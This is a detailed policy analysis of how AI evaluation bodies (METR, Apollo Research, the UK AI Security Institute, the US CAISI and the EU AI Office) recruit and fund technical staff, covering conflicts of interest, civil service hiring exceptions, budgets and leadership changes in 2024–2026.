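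Mission seems to matter a great deal to some people. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026, turning down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but moved because he thought the stakes were so high.

This doesn't always mean accepting a lower salary. The bottom of METR's advertised range is above the top of DeepMind's, so someone leaving such a DeepMind post for METR could earn a higher salary while giving up shares. Someone who turns down an offer from Anthropic or OpenAI gives up more, because those companies pay salaries as high as METR's and offer shares as well.

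### Who has moved where

The best-documented moves are from AI companies to outside evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team within about a week of Engels's departure from DeepMind, and he also chose METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to work "from the outside" to inform the public about the risks.

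Hiring two experienced people in such a short time matters to a team of METR's size. But both men already worked on AI safety, so their moves strengthened outside testing without adding anyone to the field.

Governments have recruited from the companies too. Transformer reports that Geoffrey Irving went from DeepMind to UK AISI, Simon Möller went from Google to the EU AI Office, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became an adviser to the British prime minister. UK AISI tells applicants that their colleagues will include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

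Government testing bodies also hire from each other. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the EU AI Office, while the two EU staff moved the other way. Those two moves fit the advertised pay, since UK AISI's top salaries are well above the EU's, though tax narrows the gap. Transformer doesn't report why the two left, but it describes UK AISI as having more money and less bureaucracy. Wallich left government for a non-profit, moving from UK AISI to the Constellation Institute.

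Moves into companies are harder to trace. Barnes has said that some candidates METR wanted chose a company instead. People who change employers for better pay have less reason to write publicly about it than those who resign in protest, so counting press reports would exaggerate the flow out of companies. People also move between companies. Rai notes that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the risks, had previously worked at OpenAI. A sound estimate of these moves would need the employment history of everyone who had worked in evaluation, including those who left without saying why.

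### Testing a former or future employer

These moves threaten evaluators' independence. An evaluator who used to work at an AI company may have to report that its new model is dangerous while still owning shares in the company or having close friends on the team that built the model. An evaluator who hopes to work there later has a different reason to be lenient. The pay gap adds to this temptation. Moving from a £90,000 salary at UK AISI to the lowest salary for a Preparedness researcher at OpenAI would multiply their pay by about two and a half, not counting shares.

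Bias can also make an evaluator too harsh. Someone who resigned over safety may expect to find problems at the old employer and read ambiguous results as evidence of them. Benton said that his argument was not about one company, but he also wrote that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He may well be right, but a colleague checking his work on an Anthropic model should know that he holds this opinion.

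The conflict of interest is strongest inside the companies. Anthropic, for example, advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* to build automated tests of whether a model is safe to release. If these engineers own shares in the company, a bad result that delays a launch could cost them money. Outside evaluators may own AI shares too, perhaps through a pension fund, but they have much less influence over the value of any one company.

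A company could pay its safety staff entirely in cash, but it would then need to offer much higher salaries to keep them. Staff who already held shares would also have to sell those shares for the change to work.

Evaluation bodies still have a good reason to hire people from AI companies. METR wants its incident investigators to know how companies train, contain and monitor frontier models well enough to work out what caused a failure, and there are few places outside those companies to learn this. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that people who design rules for AI need to understand in detail how models are trained. This is a convincing reason for a team to include former company employees, but they don't need to test their former employer's models if someone else on the team can do it.

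Rules on conflicts of interest differ most over who pays. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its tests and the companies could withdraw. If METR can't remove a conflict, it promises to disclose it in its report on the company.

Apollo Research does the opposite and asks companies to pay the market price for its work, on the grounds that evaluation should become a normal industry in which evaluators earn fair pay. Its safeguards are about the terms of payment:

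- It refuses work where its fee depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from companies whose models it tests or expects to test.
- It excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

METR's approach gives it less reason to fear losing a customer. Apollo's approach lets its income grow with demand, but a company unhappy with one report could take its next contract elsewhere, even if the fee didn't depend on the result.

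If a small evaluation body excludes five of its 25 technical staff because they still own shares in one company, it has 20 left to test that company's models and loses the five who know those systems best. A rule about financial interests may also fail to cover a friendship with a former manager or the hope of a job at the company next year.

Under the American government's ethics rules, experts who come from industry may have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies, and Salvador and colleagues say this makes them hesitate to join. Selling the shares removes the financial conflict more completely than disclosing them does. But an engineer who leaves a company for the testing centre at NIST may have to give up any future rise in the value of those shares as well as accept a much lower salary.

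## How did the UK recruit its government testing team?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began work in June 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, about four times as many as METR. Progress reports from its first year show that it sought well-known people early. In its first 11 weeks, it recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher. By the end of October, it had hired leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and had tripled the capacity of its research team. By February 2024, it had added leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and another 23 researchers.

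Later headcounts come from different places and don't quite agree:

| Date | Technical staff | All staff | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | over 30 | not stated | the institute's progress report |
| August 2025 | about 90 | about 250 | the institute, via Transformer |
| March 2026 | about 100 | about 200 | a secondary summary |
| July 2026 | over 100 | not stated | the institute's home page |

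The reported numbers of technical staff are consistent, but the total staff numbers are not. Taken literally, the figures mean that UK AISI gained about ten technical staff between August 2025 and March 2026 while losing about 60 of its 160 other employees. A cut that large seems unlikely while its funding was stable. More probably, only one total includes contractors or people on loan from other employers, or someone rounded loosely. The August 2025 total is safer to use because Transformer attributes it to the institute itself. The best recent figure for technical staff is the "over 100" on the AI Security Institute's home page. Not all of these people are evaluators, since the institute also works on safeguards, alignment and methods for controlling AI systems.

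The technical team's growth has slowed from about four people a month between May 2024 and August 2025 to about one a month over the next 11 months, if "over 100" means only slightly over 100. The institute was still creating new kinds of job in the summer of 2025. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* describes adverts for someone to lead work on criminal misuse and for an engineer to test how AI agents could assist criminals.

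### The budget

The British government started the institute with £100 million. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that then housed it, set its budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. According to a footnote, this money is meant to "maintain current operations". The four years at £60 million add up to £240 million, which Mint's *AI oversight* mistakenly reports as money received in 2025.

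A flat budget buys less as pay and prices rise. If inflation ran at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. The plan therefore left little room for a bigger team, which may explain much of the slowdown in hiring. If so, the institute lacked funded posts, and more good applicants would not have helped.

The budget has to cover computing, grants and other staff as well as technical staff, however. A hundred people at the top of UK AISI's pay range would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and other employer costs, less than a quarter of £60 million. The institute could probably have afforded more evaluators by spending less elsewhere, so the flat budget doesn't prove that money was the only limit.

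In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not specify a period for the funding or set a staffing target. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year and raise the budget by half. That could double the technical staff at current pay, if the institute spent it on hiring and could find enough people.

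### Class Approvals: hiring without an open competition

British civil service departments must normally fill posts by fair and open competition, which means advertising the post publicly, judging applicants by the same criteria and appointing the best one. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions. The Commission's *Exceptions* gives two grounds: the needs of the civil service justify an exception, or an exception is needed for the civil service to take part in a government employment scheme. UK AISI relied on the first ground.

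Such exceptions are fairly common. In 2024–25 the Civil Service Commission counted 4,498 among 60,544 appointments, or about 7%. But an exception can still be slow to obtain, and a researcher with another offer may not wait. From Pay Band 2 upwards, roughly director level, a department needs the Commission's approval before it makes the appointment.

UK AISI took its recruitment problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that the institute had to start work quickly and needed technical skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

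The two sides tried out a "Class Approval", in which the Commission approves a type of job and a hiring process before anyone knows who the candidates will be. The department can then make several appointments without asking again each time, as long as it keeps to those conditions. A "bulk approval", by contrast, covers a group of people whom the department has already named, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025).

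The conditions for UK AISI covered the kind of role and how the institute assessed candidates, including through technical and behavioural interviews. It had to report on its appointments, and the Commission monitored its compliance. At first the Commission allowed only a few hires. Once satisfied with the institute's process and reporting, the Commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

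For candidates, a Class Approval mainly changes what happens between the last interview and the offer. Suppose UK AISI wants to hire an experienced researcher from a company to lead a team. Without a Class Approval, it must either run a full competition, with an advert, a closing date and a comparison of all applicants, or make the case for this one person to the Commission and wait for a decision. With one, it can interview the researcher and make an offer as soon as they pass. The researcher still needs security clearance before starting. The one-week figure is what candidates expect, and the Commission does not claim that UK AISI meets it.

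These jobs are temporary. The Commission's list for April to September 2025 includes a Head of Testing, a Head of Alignment and a Research Engineer at UK AISI, all appointed in April for 24 months. The list covers both directors (Pay Band 2) and posts "equivalent" to that level, and the engineer was probably included because of their pay.

The number of people UK AISI has hired in this way is harder to establish. The Commission publishes such appointments only from Pay Band 2 upwards, so most junior and mid-level researchers would not appear. The number matters because these appointments are limited to 24 months. If all 100 technical staff were on such terms, about 50 contracts would end each year, and UK AISI would have to renew about four contracts a month or hire replacements just to stay the same size. That is roughly the rate at which it grew between May 2024 and August 2025. The real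 figure must be lower, since some staff have other kinds of contract, but a team that depends heavily on this route has to keep recruiting even when it isn't growing.

Class Approvals can't explain the start of UK AISI's growth. The institute approached the Commission only in 2024, and it had already brought in 23 researchers by early February that year and more than 30 by May. It may have made some of those early appointments under ordinary exceptions. Class Approvals are a more plausible explanation for the later rise from 30 to 90, but over the same period the institute also opened an office in San Francisco, published its first test results and became better known. Jade Leung, then its Chief Technology Officer, was well placed to know and credited the process with helping the institute compete for sought-after specialists, though she was speaking in a press notice about the scheme's success.

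### Why specialists said yes

UK AISI's early senior hires probably made it more attractive to later candidates, because researchers like to work with people they can learn from. METR lost candidates to companies because it lacked such mentors. Senior staff also helped recruit. In October 2024, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, published a post on why he had joined and why other technical people should too.

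UK AISI could also recruit from almost anywhere. It tells applicants that it can employ "nearly all nationalities" in many technical roles. When it announced its San Francisco office in May 2024, one reason it gave was access to more top talent. An engineer there could work for the British government without leaving California, although the institute's salaries would buy less in one of the most expensive cities in the world.

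The team offered researchers computing power and access to models that they could not easily get at a university. It had helped to set up Britain's fastest supercomputer by October 2023 and was testing models before release by February 2024. Late that year it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such findings give companies a reason to keep giving the institute access.

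Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately set it up to work like a start-up, free of much of the usual bureaucracy. A rough comparison is the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another British government team, which builds AI tools for public services. It began with 30 employees in November 2023. Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, reported that ten months later it had reached a little over 60% of its planned permanent size. Being an AI team inside the British government was not enough to fill its posts, but the incubator needed different skills from the institute, and its hiring target may have been more ambitious.

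### Obstacles that remain

Peter Wallich, the former UK AISI adviser, praised Class Approvals in his interview with GovInsider but described several problems they don't fully solve, including promotion and clearance rules that frustrate or restrict staff after they join.

He also criticised name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' names from reviewers to prevent bias based on sex or ethnic background. But in a field this small, much of the best evidence about candidates is public work under their own names. Reviewers who can't look up an applicant's papers or code have to rely on how well the applicant describes them, so someone who writes a polished application may beat someone who built a widely used test.

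Standardised panels create a similar problem. If interviewers must ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a common scale, they have less freedom to follow up an unusual answer. An experienced evaluator might want to spend half an hour on why a candidate distrusted a particular result. A general panel may not recognise that the distrust was justified. UK AISI's technical interviews should help, but only if the interviewers know the subject well, so its most experienced staff have to spend time on them.

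### Changes in 2026

In July 2026, the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to disband DSIT and move much of its work to a new business and science department. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. He asked the government to make sure UK AISI kept its momentum. The change could affect hiring because the Commission had given the larger allowance for exceptions to DSIT. If the new department had to renegotiate it, UK AISI could hire more slowly for a while.

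Its leadership has changed too. Leung gave up her full-time post as Chief Technology Officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She remained involved as Vice-Chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont was the institute's director in December 2025, but 11 months later de Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. Some researchers joined partly because of who was in charge, though a change of leadership doesn't necessarily lead researchers to leave.

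Meanwhile, the government has given the institute more work. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published at the end of November, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies, and asked it to publish details of new international standards. The Treasury's October package also included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab may well compete with UK AISI's biology team for staff, since few specialists understand both pathogens and AI.

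### The cost of skipping open competition, and what others could copy

Open competition protects candidates the recruiters don't already know. Employers that can approach people directly tend to find friends, former colleagues and people from the same few universities. This is a particular risk for UK AISI because its senior staff include former employees of the companies it tests. If they recruit mainly from their old teams, the institute will have more evaluators with ties to those companies and may miss good people elsewhere.

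Most of the evidence that the system works comes from the Civil Service Commission, which helped design it. The Commission (2025) reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024 and was "largely satisfied" with them. That is mildly reassuring, but the review covered the whole civil service and did not compare the people hired with those a competition might have found.

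The alternative is to check each appointment more thoroughly beforehand. The Civil Service Commission describes one department where a senior official or panel must approve the case for every exception before a compliance team records it. This makes favouritism harder but brings back the delays that UK AISI was trying to avoid.

The British compromise seems worth its drawbacks for a small number of scarce specialists on fixed terms. UK AISI still advertises many of its jobs, so outsiders can apply, and a bad appointment needn't last longer than two years. The case would be weaker for a large permanent workforce or for jobs that many people can do. The Commission could make the scheme easier to judge by publishing how many people UK AISI has hired through it at every level, how many of them answered a public advert, and how many later won a permanent post in open competition.

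Other governments could copy the basic method if their laws allow exceptions to normal hiring rules. They would approve the job and the candidate tests in advance, let specialists choose whom to hire, and check the appointments afterwards. They could also hire a few respected researchers before trying to fill junior posts. This costs little compared with a supercomputer, but it requires someone with enough authority to persuade the researchers to join.

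Some of Britain's advantages are harder to reproduce. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so UK AISI could recruit experienced people who didn't have to move. It also began testing unreleased models early, when few other governments were asking to. A country that starts now can adopt Britain's hiring rules fairly quickly, but it can't promise recruits the same access to unreleased models unless the companies agree.

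## Why has the US government's testing centre stayed small?

UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). CAISI is only five months younger. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

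In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden.

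### A few dozen people and seventeen tasks

NIST describes the centre's teams as small but doesn't give a headcount on its careers page. Transformer's comparison with UK AISI allows a rough estimate. UK AISI had just over 100 technical staff in July 2026, and a third of that is about 33 people. If Transformer was comparing all staff, the British totals of 200 to 250 would put the American centre below 67 to 83 people.

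The budget suggests a headcount at the lower end. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It adds 10% for other costs, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing, which brings the total to about $454,000 per person. At that rate, the centre's budget of roughly $15 million in 2026 would have paid for 33 people. Some have left since, according to the Associated Press, which called the centre "tiny" in November.

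The centre has many duties for a team of its size. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, it has seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. They include building national security evaluations, checking Chinese models for censorship, and helping to write security standards for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). With 33 people, including managers and support staff, the centre would have about two for each task. The plan only recommends these actions, so the centre can legally leave some undone.

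IFP estimates that doing everything would cost up to $84 million a year, and a limited version $26 million. The largest item, at $24.6 million, is developing evaluations and standards. IFP expects the tests to last for many years, which would let engineers move on to other work later. This looks optimistic, given that METR removed or changed 68 of its 170 tasks in a single revision. IFP explains its assumptions in detail, but it has also campaigned for a bigger budget, which is a reason to treat its estimate with some care.

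### $10 million or $55 million?

Of the $55 million allocated to NIST for AI research, $10 million was for the centre and $45 million was for other AI work (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research*). *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), published on the same website a month later, mistakenly reported that the centre had just received the full $55 million, the largest allocation in its history.

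Congress set a maximum for the centre's 2026 funding but a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole. The explanatory statement for the 2026 spending act, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "up to" $10 million for the centre and "no less than" $55 million for the research. Section 4 of the act, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, gives that statement effect in allocating the funds. The centre had received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

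The centre also had a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. IFP and Transformer both add half of the loan to the 2026 appropriation, for a total of $15 million.

The loan also explains why press reports disagree about how far the centre's funding lags behind that of its British counterpart. At $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 was about $89 million, or almost six times $15 million. Its £60 million for 2026/27 is about $81 million, or eight times $10 million, which is the ratio the Associated Press gave.

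IFP's cost per person shows roughly what each proposed budget would buy:

| Annual funding | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | bill in the House, H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $27 million | administration's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all tasks | 185 |
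| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

These numbers are approximate because IFP uses one salary for everyone, which is too high for office staff and too low for senior researchers.

### What direct-hire authority changes

Before the latest name change, NIST advertised for a technical evaluator on the centre's Frontier Assessment team under "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency shorten hiring for occupations in which it has a "severe shortage" of candidates. NIST checks which applicants meet the minimum requirements and sends all their names to the official making the choice, without rating and ranking them or giving preference to military veterans.

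If 60 people apply and 25 meet the minimum, the official can consider all 25 and pick the one who has found the most serious flaws in AI safeguards, even if someone else would have scored higher on a general rating scale. Federal employees who have lost their jobs elsewhere still get priority if they score at least 85 in an assessment.

Direct hire, like Britain's Class Approvals, gives the people who know the work more say in who is hired. But applicants still have to respond to a public notice by its closing date, while UK AISI can approach a researcher and make an offer after the interviews. NIST's human resources office also reads only the first two pages of a CV, which is short for a researcher with a long list of papers, though perhaps enough for an engineer.

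The power leaves most other obstacles in place:

- Federal pay limits still apply.
- Employees must be US citizens.
- They must work in person, in Washington or San Francisco.
- NIST may require a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest".

The citizenship rule probably excludes many good candidates. Britain doesn't require citizenship for many of its technical roles, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco may be able to work at UK AISI's office there but not at the American centre's.

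The trial period matters most to people leaving well-paid jobs. An engineer at an AI company would give up a higher salary, and possibly shares, for a job that could end after a year for reasons unrelated to performance, because the agency may consider its own "needs and interests" as well as the employee's work. Even if the job continues, NIST can extend the appointment only up to four years without a new competition.

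The phrase "severe shortage" is weak evidence that evaluators are scarce, because it refers to a whole occupation. NIST classified this job as IT work, which also includes people who maintain office networks. The notice shows that NIST had permission to hire faster, but not how many qualified people applied.

### From recruiting to "not hiring at this time"

The centre was trying to grow in early 2026. In March, it was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Later that month, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

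The careers page, which NIST last updated on 30 September, listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The teams are agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. The only route still listed was a research associateship with the applied systems team, through the National Academies.

NIST gave no reason and did not say when hiring stopped. It also edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, so the date may only mark the change of name. But 30 September was also the end of the fiscal year, which was the last year of the loan. If nothing replaced the loan, the centre's income fell by a third, from enough for 33 people to enough for 22. A manager who expected that would stop hiring, however many good applicants there were. This is the most convincing explanation, although the centre also had no permanent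 director and was awaiting decisions about its role.

### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer says observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Mitchell's article, from the same week, originally said Burns would leave the centre, but the Daily Signal later withdrew that statement. He may therefore have lost the director's post before he lost his job. The Associated Press says only that he was "hired and then fired within days".

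His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall left in July after three months, and a Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also became the centre's acting head. Someone who applied to the centre in early April could have seen three directors start before the end of July.

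Sources differ on whether Fall chose to go. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that he was resigning. Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department did not explain the circumstances. But Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in August that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall.

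Khanna's letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), is poor evidence that Fall was ousted. Elsewhere, it says he resigned. Two of the articles it cites for the ousting are a Wall Street Journal report from June and the Transformer article, which still calls Fall the centre's leader, so neither could have reported his departure. The evidence better supports a resignation, though officials may have pressured him to resign.

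In July the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent leader. The acting director also runs NIST, which leaves limited time to recruit researchers, and candidates cannot know who will set the centre's priorities after they join. Respected leaders helped UK AISI attract its early staff, which suggests that the lack of a permanent director makes hiring harder.

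### Cyber testing goes to the security agencies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies an important part of the centre's field. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Those agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers.

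In late March, NIST presented its centre as the government's hub for testing. The centre chaired a taskforce on national security risks from AI, whose members included the NSA and CISA. The June order reversed those roles for cyber testing but did not transfer the centre's other subjects, such as chemical and biological risks.

The administration had a reasonable argument for involving the security agencies. The NSA has far more experience of real cyberattacks than a small team at a standards institute, and a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Republican Senator Ted Budd agreed with using the NSA's expertise, but he wanted the agency to work with the centre.

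CISA is a less obvious choice because it has severe staffing problems of its own. The administration had cut its workforce by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA* reported in November that CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. That month, Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reported that the White House appeared to be sidelining CISA in an important AI security project. Moving the work there does not produce more evaluators, and the agencies may compete for the same cyber specialists.

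A week after the order, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried it out, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The halt was not complete, as reports on Chinese models continued for at least some weeks. The centre's home page at NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained that the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though the centre was supposed to study both under the AI Action Plan.

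Secrecy makes it harder to judge what the centre achieves with its staff. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. That may reflect the centre's small size. But its agreements with companies let it share results confidentially, so it could have found problems that the companies did not publicly credit to it.

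The secrecy may also put off applicants who hope to publish their work.

### What Congress, companies and the White House want

Few people in this debate argue that the centre has enough money. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked Congress to increase the centre's funding (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar request, according to the Associated Press. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

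The administration requested $27 million to fund the centre in 2027. A bill to establish the centre in law, H.R. 9363, would allow $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0, according to the committee's Republicans. The bill's Republican sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

Accounts differ on why the bill does not include that sum. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. Both explanations could be true. In any case, the bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

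The larger disagreement is about who should control the centre. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decision-makers. By November, the Associated Press's sources described an informal arrangement for officials to report to the White House.

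Transformer found that the centre had little influence on the government's decisions to restrict and then release several frontier models, even though it had apparently tested at least one of them. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objected that officials were treating model safety as a national security matter, which lets them decide in secret and neglect privacy and civil rights. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to lead AI policy, which has four leaders and no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The centre's staff could therefore end up answering to several powerful people with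 overlapping responsibilities.

### People, money or a political decision?

The centre had no jobs on offer in September 2026, so a lack of qualified people can't explain why it wasn't growing then. A shortage may explain some of the slow growth before that, when NIST was advertising jobs and asking for advice on recruitment.

The immediate limit is probably money, and how much the centre gets is a political decision. IFP argues that the administration could increase the centre's budget without waiting for Congress, because about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. Raising the budget from $15 million to $27 million would cost less than 2% of that flexible money. IFP may be too confident, because Congress specified "up to" $10 million for 2026 and the spending act restricts how agencies move money between programmes. NIST's leaders would probably have to ask the appropriations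 committees first, but the sum is small enough that a determined administration could make a good case for it.

If the American centre had much more money, the shortage of people would start to limit its growth. UK AISI's fastest sustained growth was about four technical staff a month. At that rate, and with nobody leaving, the American centre would need just over three years to grow from 33 people to the 185 that IFP's full budget would pay for.

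Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty", which would make such growth harder. A team that hires four people a month and keeps each for two years levels off at 96 people. If each stayed for four years, the longest extension in NIST's vacancy notice, it would level off at 192. To reach 185, the centre would have to persuade nearly all its recruits to stay the full four years, or hire much faster than Britain did.

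## Why has the EU AI Office found it hard to hire?

In September 2026 the EU AI Office had been recruiting for two and a half years and was collecting applications for about 40 posts, while the American centre had no vacancies. The Commission opened its first call for technology specialists on 7 March 2024, open to research scientists, software engineers and hardware specialists, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). That May it announced an office of 140 people, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit, Euronews (2024) reported.

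The AI Office took about two years to reach 140 staff. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped negotiate the AI Act, counted around 85 in December 2024. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told another MEP in June 2026 that the office had more than 140. Three press reports give figures from around 2 August 2026, when the office gained its enforcement powers: Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*; tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting; and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

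| Date | Whole office | Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60, with 140 planned | not stated | Euronews |
| December 2024 | about 85 | not stated | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | not stated | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | not stated | 36 or 37 | Stan; tportal |
| August 2026 | not stated | 71, including the compliance unit | Politis |

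A few departures, or a different way of counting assistants, could explain the small gap between the figures for the safety unit. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU was adding 38 people to the office as enforcement began. That is harder to reconcile with these figures, because in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The 38 may be the existing safety team or the posts planned for 2027.

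In autumn 2025 the office told Transformer that it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Six months after that deadline it had "more than 140". Either it hired fewer people than planned or departures offset some of the hiring. This is the best sign that the office has had trouble filling posts as well as getting them approved.

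### How many of the staff can test a model?

Most of the office's 140 staff are not evaluators. They include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. The European Commission lists six units on the office's web page, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". Two units do most of the enforcement. The safety unit supervises the most advanced models, and the compliance unit handles the AI Act's other rules.

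Virkkunen said that a majority of the safety unit, or at least 21 of its roughly 40 people, had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The compliance unit has about 35 people, including some technical staff. The European Commission (2025) advertised for a senior lawyer to lead a team there of legal officers, policy officers and technical experts. Together, the two units probably have between 20 and 50 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at UK AISI. Some of the EU's technical staff work on standards or investigations and may never run a test.

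### From application to contract

The office's July 2026 call covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The European AI Office did not say how it would divide the 40 or so posts, so the number of new evaluators could be small. A technology specialist has to go through six steps:

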